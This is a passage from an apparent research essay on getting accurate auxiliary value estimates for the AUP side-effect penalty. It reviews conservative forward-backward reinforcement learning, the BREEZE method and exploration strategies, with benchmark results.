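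Jeen and colleagues countered this by adding a conservative term like the one in CQL. Their value-conservative version lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the dataset, for many sampled rewards at once. Their measure-conservative version instead lowers the predicted time the agent will spend in future states after such actions. In one test, they removed every leftward movement from a maze dataset, and the remaining data still contained enough information to reach two goals. Ordinary FB reached neither goal, while the value-conservative version reached both.

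They also ran a larger comparison on 17 tasks with simulated robots and a maze. The exploration data came from random actions, DIAYN (an algorithm that learns distinguishable skills), and RND (an algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar states). The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results, and the maximum per task is 1,000.

| Training data | Ordinary FB | Measure-conservative | Value-conservative |
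|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps from each source | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| Full datasets, all sources | 256 | 271 | 267 |
| Full dataset, random actions | 111 | 133 | 131 |
| Full dataset, DIAYN | 269 | 283 | 280 |
| Full dataset, RND | 389 | 396 | 390 |

With little data, conservatism raised the score by up to 50%. Adding data helped more than conservatism, raising ordinary FB's score from 99 to 256. The source of the data mattered just as much, since ordinary FB scored 389 with the full RND dataset and 111 with the full dataset of random actions. AUP's auxiliary values may therefore suffer from poor data, because SafeLife's auxiliary policy pursued a single reward instead of exploring.

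Data gathered for one task were even harder to learn from. On two simulated robots whose data came from policies trained to run or walk, ordinary FB reached 10% of the score of CQL, which was given the task in advance. The measure-conservative and value-conservative versions of FB reached 56% and 68%.

### Better policies or better values?

All of these scores measure the policy's return, not the error of the Q-values. The results therefore show that conservatism can lead to better policies, but not that it leads to the more accurate Q-values the penalty needs.

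In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) plotted the successor measures and Q-values that FB learned for a simulated walking robot from RND data. Many successor measures were enormous, and a considerable number were negative, even though they represent amounts of time. The measure-conservative version of FB moved the values toward a plausible range, but much of the bias remained.

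The policies still performed well. On the full RND data for the same robot, ordinary FB scored 661 and the measure-conservative version 659. BREEZE, a new method by Zheng and colleagues whose values looked far more plausible, scored 693. So ordinary FB achieved 95% of BREEZE's score with values on the wrong scale. An AUP designer who judged the auxiliary Q-functions by how much auxiliary reward their policies collected could easily miss such an error.

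BREEZE trains partly toward the values of recorded actions, keeps its policy close to the data and uses more expressive networks. Its advantage was larger on small datasets. With 100,000 steps of RND data for the walking robot, it scored 525, compared with 264 for ordinary FB, 287 for the measure-conservative version and 350 for the value-conservative one. But Zheng and colleagues judged the values by whether they fell in a plausible range, which doesn't establish that they were accurate.

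Their results also qualify the finding that conservatism does little harm when data are plentiful. On the full DIAYN dataset for the walking robot, ordinary FB scored 338 and both conservative versions scored 268. The scores varied widely between runs, so the difference may be partly due to chance. But I wouldn't assume the conservative term is harmless, particularly for a penalty that depends on differences between actions.

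### Collecting data where it helps most

A designer who can still collect data doesn't have to sample every state and action equally often. In *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations*, Jain, Hanna and Precup (2024) train one policy to gather data for many value functions, each with its own reward and its own policy to evaluate. Their method estimates how much the return varies after each action. The data-gathering policy then takes an action more often the more its return varies and the more often the policies under evaluation choose it.

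Suppose there is one value function, and its policy chooses between two actions equally often. If the variance of the return is 9 after one action and 1 after the other, the method takes the actions in proportion to the square roots, 3 and 1, so it takes the more variable action 75% of the time. This collects more data on the action whose average return is harder to estimate.

Unlike the zero-shot experiments, these tests measured the error of the values. The method had lower error than the alternatives, one of which was to follow each policy in turn for an episode. This was true in 20-by-20 grid worlds, including a test with 40 value functions, and in two simulated robot environments. The error measure in the grid worlds weighted every state equally. These results are encouraging for AUP, which also needs many accurate values.

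But the method requires the policies to be known in advance, and Jain and colleagues leave unknown policies to future work. AUP's definition uses the best policy for each auxiliary reward, which the agent has to discover. Variance can also be low where data is missing. An unexplored corridor may lead to a perfectly predictable result, so the method still needs some random exploration to find it.

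Disagreement between networks is a more direct sign of missing data. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) trains several forward networks with one shared backward network. Every 100 steps, the agent samples many possible rewards, finds the one for which the networks' Q-values disagree most in the current state, and follows the policy for that reward. On 15 tasks in five simulated environments, this method generally reached a given score in fewer steps than choosing rewards at random, and choosing actions at random did much worse.

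This approach is promising for AUP because the agent visits an uncertain state and then pursues a reward from there, so the data gain the kind of continuation that was missing from the storeroom. For AUP, I would change the method so that the agent chooses among the auxiliary rewards that the penalty uses and measures disagreement about the gap in value between an action and the no-op. Armengol Urpí and colleagues measured returns rather than value errors, so nobody has shown that this kind of exploration makes the gaps accurate.

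Adding data later may not repair a network trained on poor data. In Jeen's 2024 thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, some models trained first on 100,000 random steps and then on the full RND data. After 250,000 further updates, they did no better than models trained from scratch. When the models instead continued learning online, none consistently improved on its starting performance after 250,000 steps. A designer who collects better auxiliary data may therefore have to retrain the Q-functions from scratch.

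More exploration also doesn't remove the dilemma Schimpf and Fluri described, between causing damage while learning in the real world and relying on values learned elsewhere. Jeen and colleagues note that running highly exploratory agents on real systems can be slow, costly or dangerous.
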